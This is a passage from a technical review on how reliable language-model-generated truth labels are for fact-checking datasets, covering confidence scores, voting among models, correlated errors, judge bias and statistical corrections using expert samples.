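The new scale alone would reduce direct contradictions, because a model that once had to choose between Misleading and False can now answer Mostly False. A rough way to allow for this is to count every claim in the August version with verdicts three or four steps apart, which gives 109 claims, or 11%. That is still only about half of 21%, so something other than the scale probably helped too, but the results can't show whether it was the search, the reasoning, the newer models or an easier set of claims.

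Search may be one cause of the differences. The May version included Gemini 3 Pro with and without search, and the two setups gave the same verdict on only 75% of claims. To separate the causes, Lenz would have to run the same claims several times and change one thing at a time.

### Confidence scores

A model's stated confidence is hard to use for finding doubtful labels because it is usually high. In the August version, 76% of all answers had a confidence score of 9 or 10.

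Confidence scores also aren't comparable across models. Gemini gave 96% of claims a 9 or 10 and used only four of the ten possible scores, while Fable gave a 9 or 10 to about half the claims. A rule such as "have a person check everything below 8" would therefore select very different numbers of claims depending on the model. Alpha was 0.44 for the confidence scores, compared with 0.77 for the verdicts.

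Low scores do help to predict disagreement. Lenz grouped the claims by the lowest score that any of the five models gave:

| Lowest of the five scores | Claims | Not unanimous | Two or more steps apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 149 | 86% | 54% |
| 9 or 10 | 451 | 36% | 3% |
| 10 | 126 | 9% | 0% |

This pattern is strong but not very useful by itself, since anyone who has asked five models can already see whether they disagree. It would be more useful if one model's score predicted the others' answers. Lenz concludes that a single model's confidence doesn't do this, but judging by its own counts, Fable's appears to do so to some extent. Fable gave a score of 6 or lower on 121 of the 149 claims in the first row. At least 43% of those 121 claims had verdicts two or more steps apart, compared with 23% of all claims. The 43% is a minimum because it assumes that all the other 28 claims in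 the row had verdicts that far apart.

None of this shows whether a confident answer is correct. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) tested that in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, using 100 trivia questions and models from two families. A randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 95% of the time. That is impressive, although the models made only nine and eight errors. On 100 claims from biographies, a task closer to fact-checking, the gap in confidence between supported and contradicted claims was modest. Rewording the request for a confidence score also moved 4% to 9% of answers across a cut-off of 0.8.

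There may be better measures of confidence than the one the model states. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) combines the model's internal probabilities with the consistency of its reasoning. On three fact-checking datasets, the combined measure matched actual accuracy more closely than the model's stated confidence did.

### Model size, language and region

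In *Scaling Truth*, Qazi, Khan and colleagues (2025) did have reference labels. They tested nine models on 5,000 claims in 47 languages, using ratings from 174 fact-checking organisations. They kept only claims rated simply true or false, which makes the task easier than Lenz's. The models had no web search, and all of them are now old.

The prompts were either simple questions such as "Is this true?", in the language of the claim, or longer instructions in English to act as a professional fact-checker. Two annotators read each reply to the simple questions and recorded it as true, false or other. "Other" included refusals, partial verdicts and hedged ones such as "likely true". These are approximate results for three of the models with the longer instructions:

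| Model | Gave a firm verdict | Firm verdicts that were right | Right, as a share of all claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 88% | 60% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 38% | 89% | 34% |
| o1-preview | 72% | 84% | 61% |

The last column multiplies the other two. Llama, the smallest of the three models, gave firm verdicts on nearly every claim but was right about as often as a program that always answered "false" (59%). GPT-4o was much more accurate when it gave a firm verdict, but it did so on fewer than two claims in five. OpenAI's reasoning model, o1-preview, came closest to combining accuracy with frequent firm verdicts, but it cost 40 times as much per claim as GPT-4o.

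Qazi and colleagues compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which less able people overestimate themselves the most. The comparison goes too far, because the study measured how often a model gave a firm verdict, not how confident it was. A model that answered "probably false" to most false claims would count as unsure under this measure, even if it were nearly always right.

When the models gave a firm verdict, they were up to 4.3% less accurate on Portuguese and Hindi claims than on English ones. They also gave fewer firm verdicts in all three languages that the researchers compared with English.

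Differences between regions were larger. Qazi and colleagues tested nine models on 1,000 claims about the Global North (mainly Europe, North America and the richer countries of Asia and Oceania) and 1,000 about the Global South. Half the claims in each set were true and half were false. In five of the models, accuracy on firm verdicts was 6% to 12% lower for the Global South. GPT-4o's accuracy was only 3.9% lower, which could be chance, but it gave a firm verdict on just 224 southern claims and 509 northern ones. Llama 2 7B gave one on 872 southern claims and 958 northern ones.

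A dataset that used GPT-4o's labels and dropped the unsure ones would therefore lose more than three-quarters of its claims about the Global South. Using Llama's labels instead would keep most of those claims but introduce many more errors. Web search should reduce both problems for current models, though probably less for countries and languages with less information online.

### Does it help to let the models vote?

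If no single model is reliable, an obvious remedy is to ask several and take the majority label. Suppose three models each label 80% of claims correctly, with only true and false to choose from, and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

If three models are each 80% accurate and their errors are independent, taking the majority vote raises accuracy to 89.6%. If all three are wrong about the same claims, accuracy stays at 80%. Voting can also lower accuracy. In 100 claims, each model makes 20 mistakes, for a total of 60, and if exactly two models are wrong about each of 30 claims, the majority is right on only 70.

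Voting among models helps less when their mistakes overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. This limits the benefit of voting, because a researcher would naturally pick the most accurate models for the panel.

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured the overlap for 28 models on four tasks, one of which was judging whether evidence supports a claim. In the simplest version of their mathematical model, a shared component and an individual one together determine whether a labeller gets a claim right. Voting averages out the individual components but leaves the shared one. If each labeller is right with probability *p* and the correlation between them is ρ, the accuracy of an unlimited number of voters is

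Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For open models from different families, the average correlation was about 0.6. With *p* = 0.8, the formula gives about 86%, so an unlimited number of such models would do worse than three independent ones. The correlation varied a lot between pairs, and across most of its range unlimited voting would leave anywhere from 21% to 90% of a single model's errors.

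### Voting on election posts

In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) used voting among six models to label 97,696 X posts about the 2024 US election. The models, two each from the GPT, Gemini and Llama families, decided whether each post contained conspiracy, sensationalism, hate speech, speculation or satire. These labels describe the type of content rather than its truth, since a speculative post may turn out to be right.

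For a random 1,000 posts, three crowd workers answered the same questions, and the majority answer became the reference label. Wang and colleagues then tested every possible group of three models, applying a category when at least two of the three did. These are Cohen's kappas against the crowd workers' majority for three of the categories:

| Category | Average single model | Best single model | Average vote of three |
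|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Hate speech | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Speculation | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.31 |

A vote usually beat the average model but not the best one, and votes of five models did slightly worse than votes of three. For the final dataset, the researchers used the best group of three for each category. They chose each group by its agreement with the labels on the same 1,000 posts, so the groups will probably do a little worse on the other posts.

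The low kappas for speculation are partly due to unreliable reference labels, since the crowd workers' average kappa with each other was only 0.21. The models agreed with each other more than the workers did. Wang and colleagues treat this as a sign of reliability, but it could equally come from shared mistakes.

### Votes that helped and votes that didn't

Combining the answers of several models has had mixed results on other tasks. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026), a vote of three models found more of the posts that broke a platform's rules than single models did, and raised fewer false alarms, but it scored slightly below one trained human reviewer. In *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026), eleven models sorted texts such as news articles and film reviews, and the majority vote came close to the best single model but did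 not always beat it.

On questions about Colombian law, a majority vote was less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time and the best single model 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Because their mistakes were so similar, the weaker models could outvote the better ones.

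Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found the same problem in a task close to comparing a claim with evidence. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference label was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli calculated how many independent voters the panel was worth with a standard formula from survey statistics, in which *k* is the number of models and φ the average correlation between their errors:

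*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

The panel was right on 72.0% of the 1,000 sentence pairs in the main test, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. In two other tests, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Weighting the votes by each model's accuracy barely helped. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, so some of the answers counted as shared errors may be reasonable minority readings.

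In most of these studies, the best single model is known only in hindsight, after its labels have been compared with human ones. Without human labels, a vote among models is a reasonable protection against picking a bad one, but it is less useful for improving on the best model's labels.

Asking the same model several times is cheaper, but the answers are even less independent. Li and Hai found that taking the majority of three answers from one model was almost no better than using a single answer. In the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues, the models repeated 6 of their 17 wrong answers in all three extra attempts. Pavlíček and colleagues got better results by changing the order of the evidence each time. Five votes from their 9B model raised the number of correct labels from 186 to 196 out of 300, although the gain could plausibly be anything from about 1 to 20 claims. Changing the order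 may stop the model from relying too heavily on whichever passage comes first.

Even a unanimous vote is weaker evidence than it looks. When all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine equally accurate models with independent errors would almost never all be wrong together. If the 365 unanimous verdicts in Lenz's study had the same error rate, about 33 would be wrong, and comparing the five models' verdicts would not reveal which.

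## What goes wrong when model labels are used to score other systems?

When a language model labels the claims and the systems being scored are also language models, the wrong labels are often related to the systems' mistakes. A worse system can then beat a better one by a wide margin, even if only 10% of the labels are wrong. If the wrong labels are unrelated to the systems' mistakes, scores will generally be somewhat too low, but the best system will usually still come first.

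### Independent errors

Take a dataset with only two labels, true and false. A scored system is right with probability *a*, and a label is right with probability *q*. The system gets a point when it and the label are both right, which happens with probability *aq* if their mistakes are independent. It also gets a point when both are wrong, because with only two labels they must then have given the same wrong answer. The expected score is

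*aq* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*)

If the labels are 90% accurate, a system that is also 90% accurate scores 82% (0.81 + 0.01). A perfect system scores 90%, and a system that guesses at random still scores 50%.

If label errors are independent and the labels are right more than half the time, the more accurate system still has the higher expected score, but its lead shrinks. With 90% accurate labels, a true lead of 5 points looks like a lead of 4, and a researcher needs roughly 1.6 times as many claims to detect it. Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, calculated how many noisily labelled test items are worth one perfectly labelled item, and found that the number can be surprisingly low.

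With three or more possible labels, a system's answer and the model's label can both be wrong without matching, so the system gains less from being wrong when the label is also wrong.

### A reversed ranking

Now suppose the labels are still 90% accurate and we score two systems. System A is 90% accurate, and its mistakes are independent of the labeller's. System B is 85% accurate, and it makes every mistake the labeller makes, plus a few of its own.

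| Out of 100 claims | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Label right, system right | 81 | 85 |
| Label right, system wrong | 9 | 5 |
| Label wrong, system right | 9 | 0 |
| Label wrong, system wrong | 1 | 10 |
| True accuracy | 90% | 85% |
| Score | 82% | 95% |

System B is 5 points less accurate than System A but scores 13 points higher against the model's labels. Ten of System B's points come from repeating the labeller's mistakes, while System A loses 9 points for being right where the label is wrong.

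Even when the accuracy of the labels is known, a system's score against them gives only a range for its true accuracy. If 90% of the labels are correct, a system that scores 82% could have a true accuracy anywhere from 72% to 92%, and one that scores 95% could have a true accuracy from 85% to 95%. Lam and Stork derived bounds of this kind for labellers and systems whose errors are related.

The score can also fall when a system improves. If System B's developers fix the ten mistakes that it shares with the labeller, its accuracy rises from 85% to 95% and its score falls from 95% to 85%. A developer who trusted the score would undo the improvement. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, quote the researcher Ian Soboroff's warning that letting a language model write the truth data means "setting that LLM as a ceiling on performance". The effect in this example is worse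 than a ceiling, because a system that becomes more accurate than the labeller loses points.

This problem is older than language models. Cormack and Kołcz, in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, noted that labels from user feedback contained more errors than the best spam filters made. They considered such labels fine for training a filter but a problem for evaluating one.

A more general formula shows what has to hold for a comparison to be fair. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, separates two rates: the share of a system's right answers that the judge marks right (*s*), and the share of its wrong answers that the judge marks wrong (*t*). The score is then

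*as* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *t*)

For System A, both rates are 90%. For System B, *s* is 100% but *t* is 33%, because the labels catch only 5 of its 15 mistakes. Comparing raw scores is safe only if the rates are about the same for both systems.

Fiedler gives a real example from biology questions in an exam benchmark, where two models graded other models' answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the two judges put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. They could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, accepting the right ones only 9 and 18 percentage points more often, compared with 38 and 53 points for Qwen. One of the judges was a newer Gemma model, so favouritism towards a judge's own model family can't explain the result.

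### How many mistakes models share

System B is an extreme case, since only a copy of the labeller would share all of its mistakes, but real models do share many of them. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent models would.

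If a 90% accurate system had errors correlated this strongly with those of a 90% accurate labeller, it would score about 92%, ten points more than System A. The correlation between leading models and small open ones was only 0.07, which would give a score of about 83%. Two equally accurate systems could therefore score nine points apart because one makes errors more like the labeller's. This is only an illustration, because the small models in the study were much less accurate and the task wasn't fact-checking. Some of the shared errors may also be mistakes in the benchmark, since two models that are both right about a mislabelled item are counted as sharing an error.

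Hossain and colleagues found about as much correlation between leading models from different companies as among Google's Gemini models. Choosing a labeller from a different company than the scored system is still sensible, but it doesn't make their errors independent.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* used one model's answers to multiple-choice questions as the answer key for scoring other models. Whichever model supplied the key, the scores were too high for models weaker than it, often most of all for those from its own company, and too low for better ones. Scoring with model labels is circular because a system gets credit for matching the labeller's answers, whether or not they are right.

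High agreement between two labellers doesn't rule this out. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) compared commercial question-answering products, using judges from different model families that agreed on 98.9% of gradings. But when only two judges were available, the rule for breaking ties systematically hurt one vendor. Adding the missing judges reversed all 12 of those tie-break decisions.

### Favouring relatives

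A model that grades a system's full answer may also prefer writing that resembles its own. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four open families compare answers in pairs. An answer got 3.4 to 8.4 points more support from a judge in its own family than from the other judges. Accounting for people's judgements of quality didn't reduce the effect, but accounting for how predictable the judge found the text removed more than half of it, which suggests that the judges preferred familiar wording.

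Other results depend on the models and the task. In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT and Claude judges favoured models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found less self-preference in larger models, although reasoning models still showed some. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that, even after controlling for accuracy, judges favour models that behave like them, whether or not they are related.

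*Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) found little or no self-preference on short factual answers. This is reassuring for truth labels, since a verdict such as "false" has no writing style for a model to prefer. When a fixed set of labels is used to score one-word verdicts, the main concern is mistakes shared by the labeling model and the system being scored. Style matters again when a model also grades the system's explanations.

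A labeller can favour a system trained on its output, even if the two models are otherwise unrelated. *Preference Leakage* (2025) measured how much judges favoured models trained on data from the judge or a related model. The bias score was 23.6% when the judge had generated the training data, 8.9% when another model in the same series had, and 2.8% when the data came from a different series in the same family.

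The damage can be much smaller when the task is to pick a label. *How Many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) trained and tested a small classifier on labels from the same source. On a mixed test set, the classifier scored 90.2% against that source's labels and 89.6% against labels from a model in another family, although the two labellers may have shared some mistakes.

### Scored against their own votes

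In *Fact or Fiction?*, Chatrath, Lotif and Raza (2024) tested whether small open models could label political news as factually correct or incorrect. They collected 6,100 articles and labeled them with five models from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Phi families. Human reviewers then checked the models' majority labels, and a senior reviewer settled unresolved cases. The researchers called the reviewed labels "gold" and scored the same five models against them. Llama 3 8B did best, matching 89.3% of the labels when its prompt included five examples. The lowest score was 74.5%, for a model given no examples.

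These scores are probably too high, because the labels began as the models' own votes. Suppose five programs label articles by flipping coins, and the majority becomes the gold label. Each program is right only 50% of the time, but it matches the gold label 69% of the time because its own vote helps decide the majority. Real models also share mistakes, which makes them match the majority even more often.

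Human review limits the problem, because a model loses its undeserved point whenever a reviewer corrects a wrong label. It would eliminate the problem if reviewers found every mistake. But to correct a mistake, they have to overrule a label that several models agreed on, and Dietz and colleagues cite experiments in which people who saw a model's answer first tended to go along with it even when it was demonstrably wrong. Mistakes are also easier to miss in an article than in a single sentence, because an article contains many claims.

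Chatrath and colleagues also had two outside models, GPT-4o-mini and the larger Llama 3.1 70B, judge the labels on 500 articles:

| Small model | Agreement with gold labels | Judged correct by GPT-4o-mini | Judged correct by Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 87.2% | 76.4% | 79.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.0% | 70.8% | 73.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 81.4% | 74.2% | 71.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 84.0% | 77.2% | 77.6% |
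| Phi 3 Medium | 84.0% | 74.4% | 74.0% |

Every model agreed with the gold labels about 5 to 11 points more than with either judge. Inflated gold labels would produce this gap, but mistakes by the judges would too, so the table can't show how large the inflation is.

The top-ranked model also changes with the judge. GPT-4o-mini ranked Gemma first, while the large Llama model ranked a small Llama model first. The large Llama model gave both small Llama models higher scores than GPT-4o-mini did, and gave Mistral a lower score. These differences are only 2 or 3 points and could be due to chance, but they are as large as many of the gaps that researchers use to rank systems.

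### The same systems with a model's labels and with people's

A more direct test is to score the same systems twice, once with labels from a model and once with labels from people. Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) did this in *PremiseCheck* for systems that look for factual errors in peer reviewers' comments. One system, GPT-5.5, read the scientific paper and judged the whole comment. The other, PremiseCheck, had GPT-5.5 split the comment into explicit statements without reading the paper, then had the cheaper model JEV check each statement against the paper.

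Scientists had already judged which comments on natural-science papers were correct. GPT-5.5 only had to read their reasons for rejecting a comment and decide whether the comment contained a factual error or merely showed poor judgement. Two of the researchers also labelled 178 comments in this way, without seeing GPT-5.5's labels. They agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.70, and GPT-5.5 agreed with them at kappas of 0.76 and 0.77.

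Each score below is the percent chance that a system rates a randomly chosen factual error as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct comment, so guessing would score 50.

| Who decided which errors were factual | GPT-5.5 alone | PremiseCheck | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 67.8 | 67.5 | −0.3 (−8.9 to +7.6) |
| First researcher | 64.6 | 62.4 | −2.2 (−12.3 to +7.2) |
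| Second researcher | 69.0 | 69.1 | +0.2 (−9.4 to +9.0) |
| Both researchers | 67.1 | 69.8 | +2.7 (−6.9 to +11.6) |
| Either researcher | 66.2 | 62.5 | −3.7 (−13.8 to +5.4) |

Song and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.5's labels did not favour GPT-5.5. The table fits that conclusion, since the difference with GPT-5.5's labels is in the middle of the differences with human labels. But only 47 to 71 comments counted as factual errors, so the intervals are 16 to 20 points wide, and a moderate bias could have gone unnoticed.

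The test was also easy for GPT-5.5, because experts had already judged whether each comment was correct and GPT-5.5 only had to classify the errors they found. Both systems also use GPT-5.5, so any advantage for systems that resemble the labeller could partly cancel out. JEV may not be independent of GPT-5.5 either, since language models repeated nearly all of JEV's confident errors in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026). The result gives some support for letting a model do a narrow part of the labelling after experts have judged correctness, but it is little evidence about labels that a model produces entirely on its own.

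### What search-engine research suggests

Researchers who test search engines need labels for whether a document is relevant to a query. They have found that ranking search engines by model labels often gives much the same order as ranking them by human labels, even when many individual labels differ.

Researchers usually compare rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of systems in the same order and 0 if they agree on half the pairs. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025) cites studies with values typically above 0.85, although the models gave higher relevance grades than people did on average. *NormasTCU* (2026), a collection of documents in Brazilian Portuguese, reports values of 0.79 to 0.87 on one measure. Human labels weren't always better, since one annotator's labels moved the third-best system down to ninth.

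Using model labels to rank search engines is reasonable if the labelling errors affect all the engines alike. A labeller that overrates every engine equally raises all the scores without changing their order, and random errors average out over enough queries.

But *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) points out that including many systems of very different quality makes a high tau easier to get, even if the labels can't separate the best few. Tau counts easy pairs, such as an excellent search engine and a terrible one, as much as hard ones.

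Dietz and colleagues show what happens when the systems start to use the labeller. They took 60 systems from a 2024 competition and compared human labels with those of UMBRELA, a tool that uses a language model to grade relevance. They then used UMBRELA's grades to reorder each system's results and scored the systems again:

| | Kendall's tau | Pairs of systems in a different order |
|---|---|---|
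| Original systems | 0.84 | 8% |
| Reordered with UMBRELA's grades | 0.63 | 18% |
| Reordered, top 20 only | 0.44 | 28% |

(The last percentage is calculated from the tau, ignoring ties.) The reordering improved the results according to the human labels, so a developer would have good reason to do it. But 12 systems now scored above 0.95 out of 1 with UMBRELA's labels and only 0.68 to 0.72 with human labels. Reusing the exact grades is an extreme case, but a system can get similar help without them. In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) tuned a system to score well with its judge and got near-perfect scores when parts of the evaluation, such as the prompt, leaked or were predictable.

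### When this carries over to truth labels

A traditional search engine might match words across millions of documents, while a relevance labeller reads one document at a time. Because they work so differently, there is little reason to expect them to make the same mistakes.

A fact-checking system and a labeller model usually do the same job. Both read a claim, often search the same web, and choose from the same set of labels. Both are also now likely to be language models. Fact-checking systems are therefore much closer to the systems that used UMBRELA than to the original ones. A claim that misleads the labeller, such as one whose wording suggests the wrong year, may well mislead the system too.

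In *On the Viability of Exploiting Large Language Models for Misinformation Annotation*, Landrove, Fernández-Pichel and Losada had GPT-4o-mini label health documents for three collections. It labelled their usefulness, whether they supported a treatment, and their credibility, which are judgments between relevance and truth. Its agreement with human labels, measured by kappa, reached 0.59 for usefulness and about 0.5 for support, but never exceeded 0.04 for credibility. An earlier study found a median kappa of 0.44 between people judging credibility, so the difficulty of the task doesn't fully explain the model's low agreement.

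Landrove and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini's labels to rank the search systems in each collection. They compared these rankings with the human ones on a similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top places. The score was 0.72 for the 2019 collection, 0.86 for 2022 and only 0.15 for 2021. They suggest that the 2021 task was harder. They had chosen the prompt using documents from the 2021 collection, so an untested prompt can't explain the low score. GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, and a current one might do better, but a researcher without human labels could not have known which year's ranking was unreliable.

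Model-made truth labels are therefore most useful for ranking systems that differ a lot in accuracy and don't use the labeller, a closely related model, or training data produced by either. They can probably separate a system that is right 60% of the time from one that is right 85%. They are much less suitable for choosing between two strong systems whose accuracy differs by only a couple of percentage points, or for testing whether a new system is better than the labeller. A system unlike the labeller may also be underrated, as MiniCheck perhaps was in the ClearFacts ranking.

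## How can the labels be checked and corrected?

If a labeller model and the systems scored against it make the same mistakes, the scores won't reveal them. Researchers have to get expert labels for some of the claims and compare them with the model's. A few hundred expert labels are often enough to estimate how many of the model's labels are wrong and to correct totals, but researchers can fix individual labels only for the claims an expert has checked.

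### Drawing the sample

Suppose a model has labelled 3,000 claims false and 7,000 true. Researchers pick 500 at random for experts to label. The experts get each claim, the original post and the reference time, and search for evidence themselves. They don't see the model's label or explanation. Ideally they don't see the pages it found either, since a one-sided set of pages can lead an expert to the same wrong verdict as the model. Two experts should label at least part of the sample independently, so readers know how often experts agree.

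The researchers then publish a confusion matrix with an interval for each of the model's labels:

| | Experts: false | Experts: true | Model's label correct (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: false | 110 | 45 | 71% (63% to 78%) |
| Model: true | 10 | 335 | 97% (95% to 98%) |

The model and the experts agree on 89% of the claims, but more than a quarter of the model's "false" labels are wrong.

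If one label is rare, researchers can draw a separate random sample for each of the model's labels and weight the results. They should sample every label. MASH's reviewers skipped the posts that Gemini had called unverifiable, so nobody knows how many of those were verifiable. The sample must also include claims on which several models agree, though researchers are often tempted to skip these to save time.

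### A blind review of 100 accepted claims

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) reports the findings of such a review. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about heart disease from memory. GPT-4.1-mini then split the answers into claims and compared each one with passages from European treatment guidelines.

The researchers first checked all 606 of GPT-4.1-mini's refutations, many of which concerned the same claim in repeated runs. The claim contradicted the guidelines in only 284 cases (47%). It agreed with the guidelines in another 235, was correct according to some other source in 50, and followed a different edition in 37.

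This check couldn't reveal wrong claims that the model had accepted. The researchers therefore had a second model, GPT-5.4, judge 300 of the accepted claims, and it disputed 11. A physician reviewed those 11 and a random 89 of the other 289 without seeing either model's verdict.

| | Claims | Reviewed | Found wrong | Estimated wrong in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models accepted | 289 | 89 | 2 | 6.5 |
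| GPT-5.4 disputed | 11 | 11 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 300 | 100 | 5 | 9.5 (3.2%) |

The estimated error rate of 3.2% has an interval of 0.7% to 6.7%. Dividing the 5 errors by the 100 reviewed claims would give 5%, which is too high because the sample included every disputed claim but less than a third of the rest.

The disputed claims were wrong about twelve times as often as the others. But roughly two-thirds of the estimated errors are among the claims that both models accepted, simply because there are so many more of them. A review of only the disputed claims would have missed these errors. (The two-thirds is very uncertain, since it depends on just two errors.)

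Only one physician, who was also an author, reviewed the claims. The model had accepted all 100 of them, so a reviewer who knew the design could infer the model's verdict. Mixing in refuted claims would have prevented this. Two of the five errors were the same wrong heart-rate threshold in different answers, so the claims weren't fully independent and the interval may be a little too narrow.

### Sending doubtful labels to people

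Checking a random sample shows how common errors are, but it is an inefficient way to find them. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, tried to direct reviewers to the most likely errors in two datasets that pair English sentences with formulas in first-order logic, a notation that computers can reason with. They checked 275 items from FOLIO and 100 from MALLS by hand and found that about 42% of the formulas in each were wrong. When they corrected the formulas, the measured accuracy of three models rose by 11 to 23 points.

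They then tested how much of this work a model could save. The model reads a sentence and its formula and answers "yes" (correct), "no" or "?" (ambiguous or uncertain). If it answers "no" or "?", it also proposes a new formula. People review the unreadable answers first, then "?", "no" and finally "yes". With the Gemma 4 model, FOLIO reached 90% accuracy after people had reviewed about 20% of the items, and MALLS after about 5%. If people had reviewed the original formulas in random order, they would have had to check 76% of them in each dataset to reach the same accuracy.

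Part of this saving comes from Gemma's corrections, which replace the original formulas before review. When Gemma rewrote every formula and simulated reviewers checked the results in random order, they needed to review 61% of FOLIO and 29% of MALLS. The simulation assumed that reviewers fixed every error they saw.

This method is bad at finding errors that the model approves. Gemma answered "yes" for about half the items, and over 97% of those were correct. The other two models were less reliable, and across all three, about 90% of the approved formulas in these two datasets were correct. People review the approved items last, so if they stop at 90% accuracy, they may never see the remaining errors. In a fact-checking dataset, these would be the claims that mislead both the labeller and the checking model, and they may well mislead the systems being scored too.

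The savings also depend on how common errors are. Gemma rejected only about 3% of the correct formulas in FOLIO, and most of its rejections were justified. GPT-4.1-mini wrongly refuted only about 2% of the correct cardiology claims, but so few claims were wrong that these mistakes made up 39% of its refutations. Brunello and colleagues recommend testing the method on a small set of checked items before using it on a new dataset.

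A more laborious option is to have a person and a model each label every claim, and send their disagreements to a second person. *When Hate Meets Facts* did this to label 1,615 claims by whether they deserved a fact-check. The second person saw both labels in random order, without knowing which came from the model, and chose the final label for 754 claims. The final labels agreed closely with those from a process using only people (kappa 0.80). This agreement is much better evidence than the similar totals, although one annotator's labels went into both processes and probably raised it. The mixed process took 2,369 human judgements, compared with 4,918 for the people-only process.

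If researchers can't pay people to check every claim, they can send experts all the claims with doubtful labels plus a random share of the rest, such as one in 50. They can use the random share to estimate how many errors remain among the labels that didn't seem doubtful.

### Correcting a proportion

Researchers can also use expert labels to correct a total. In the example, the model calls 30% of the 10,000 claims false. In the random sample of 500, it calls 155 (31%) false and the experts call 120 (24%) false. The experts' figure is 7 points lower, so we take 7 points off the model's overall figure:

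30% + (24% − 31%) = 23%

The model labels a slightly larger share of claims as false in the sample than in the full dataset, so the experts' figure of 24% for the sample is probably a bit too high for the full dataset.

This is the simplest case of a method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed for averages and many other statistics. Their 95% interval for an average is the corrected figure plus or minus

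1.96 × √(*V*ₑ / *n* + *V*ₘ / *N*)

Here *n* is the number of expert labels, *N* the number of model labels, *V*ₑ the variance of the difference between expert and model labels, and *V*ₘ the variance of the model's labels. With false counted as 1 and true as 0, the confusion matrix gives *V*ₑ = 0.105, and *V*ₘ is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The margin is 3.0 points, so the interval runs from about 20% to 26%. (The formula treats the sample and the dataset as separate, but the margin barely changes if one contains the other.)

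With the 500 expert labels alone, the margin would be 3.7 points, and reducing it to 3.0 would take about 790 expert labels. The model's labels alone would give a margin of only 0.9 points, but their estimate of 30% would be wrong.

The researchers can use the same formula to plan how many expert labels to collect. For a margin of 2 points, they would need about 1,260 with the correction, or 1,750 without it. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for such calculations and warns that people who treat model labels as expert labels will plan samples that are too small.

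### Correcting a system's score

A system's score is also an average, so it can be corrected in the same way. In the earlier example, System A scored 82% against the model's labels, and the less accurate System B scored 95%. With expert labels, A's score would on average be 8 points higher and B's 10 points lower. Applying these differences gives the true accuracies, 90% for A and 85% for B, which restores the correct ranking.

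However, with 500 expert labels, A's corrected lead of 5 points has a margin of error of about 5 points. Scoring both systems on the 500 expert labels alone would reduce the margin to about 4 points, assuming the systems' mistakes are unrelated on the claims the model labelled correctly. The model's labels are so misleading about the difference between these systems that using them adds more noise than information.

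*PPI++* (2023) deals with this problem by using the data to choose how much weight to give the model's labels. Full weight gives the ordinary correction, and zero weight gives the estimate from expert labels alone. This protects researchers from a bad labeller, but such a labeller still adds little information. Comparing systems that perform similarly still takes a lot of expert labels.

### What the corrections require

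The simple correction needs a random sample in which every claim had the same chance of selection. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, allow the chances to differ, so researchers can check doubtful claims more often. Their method, design-based supervised learning, leaves unchecked claims at the predicted value and gives each checked claim a new one:

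predicted value + (expert's value − predicted value) / chance of selection

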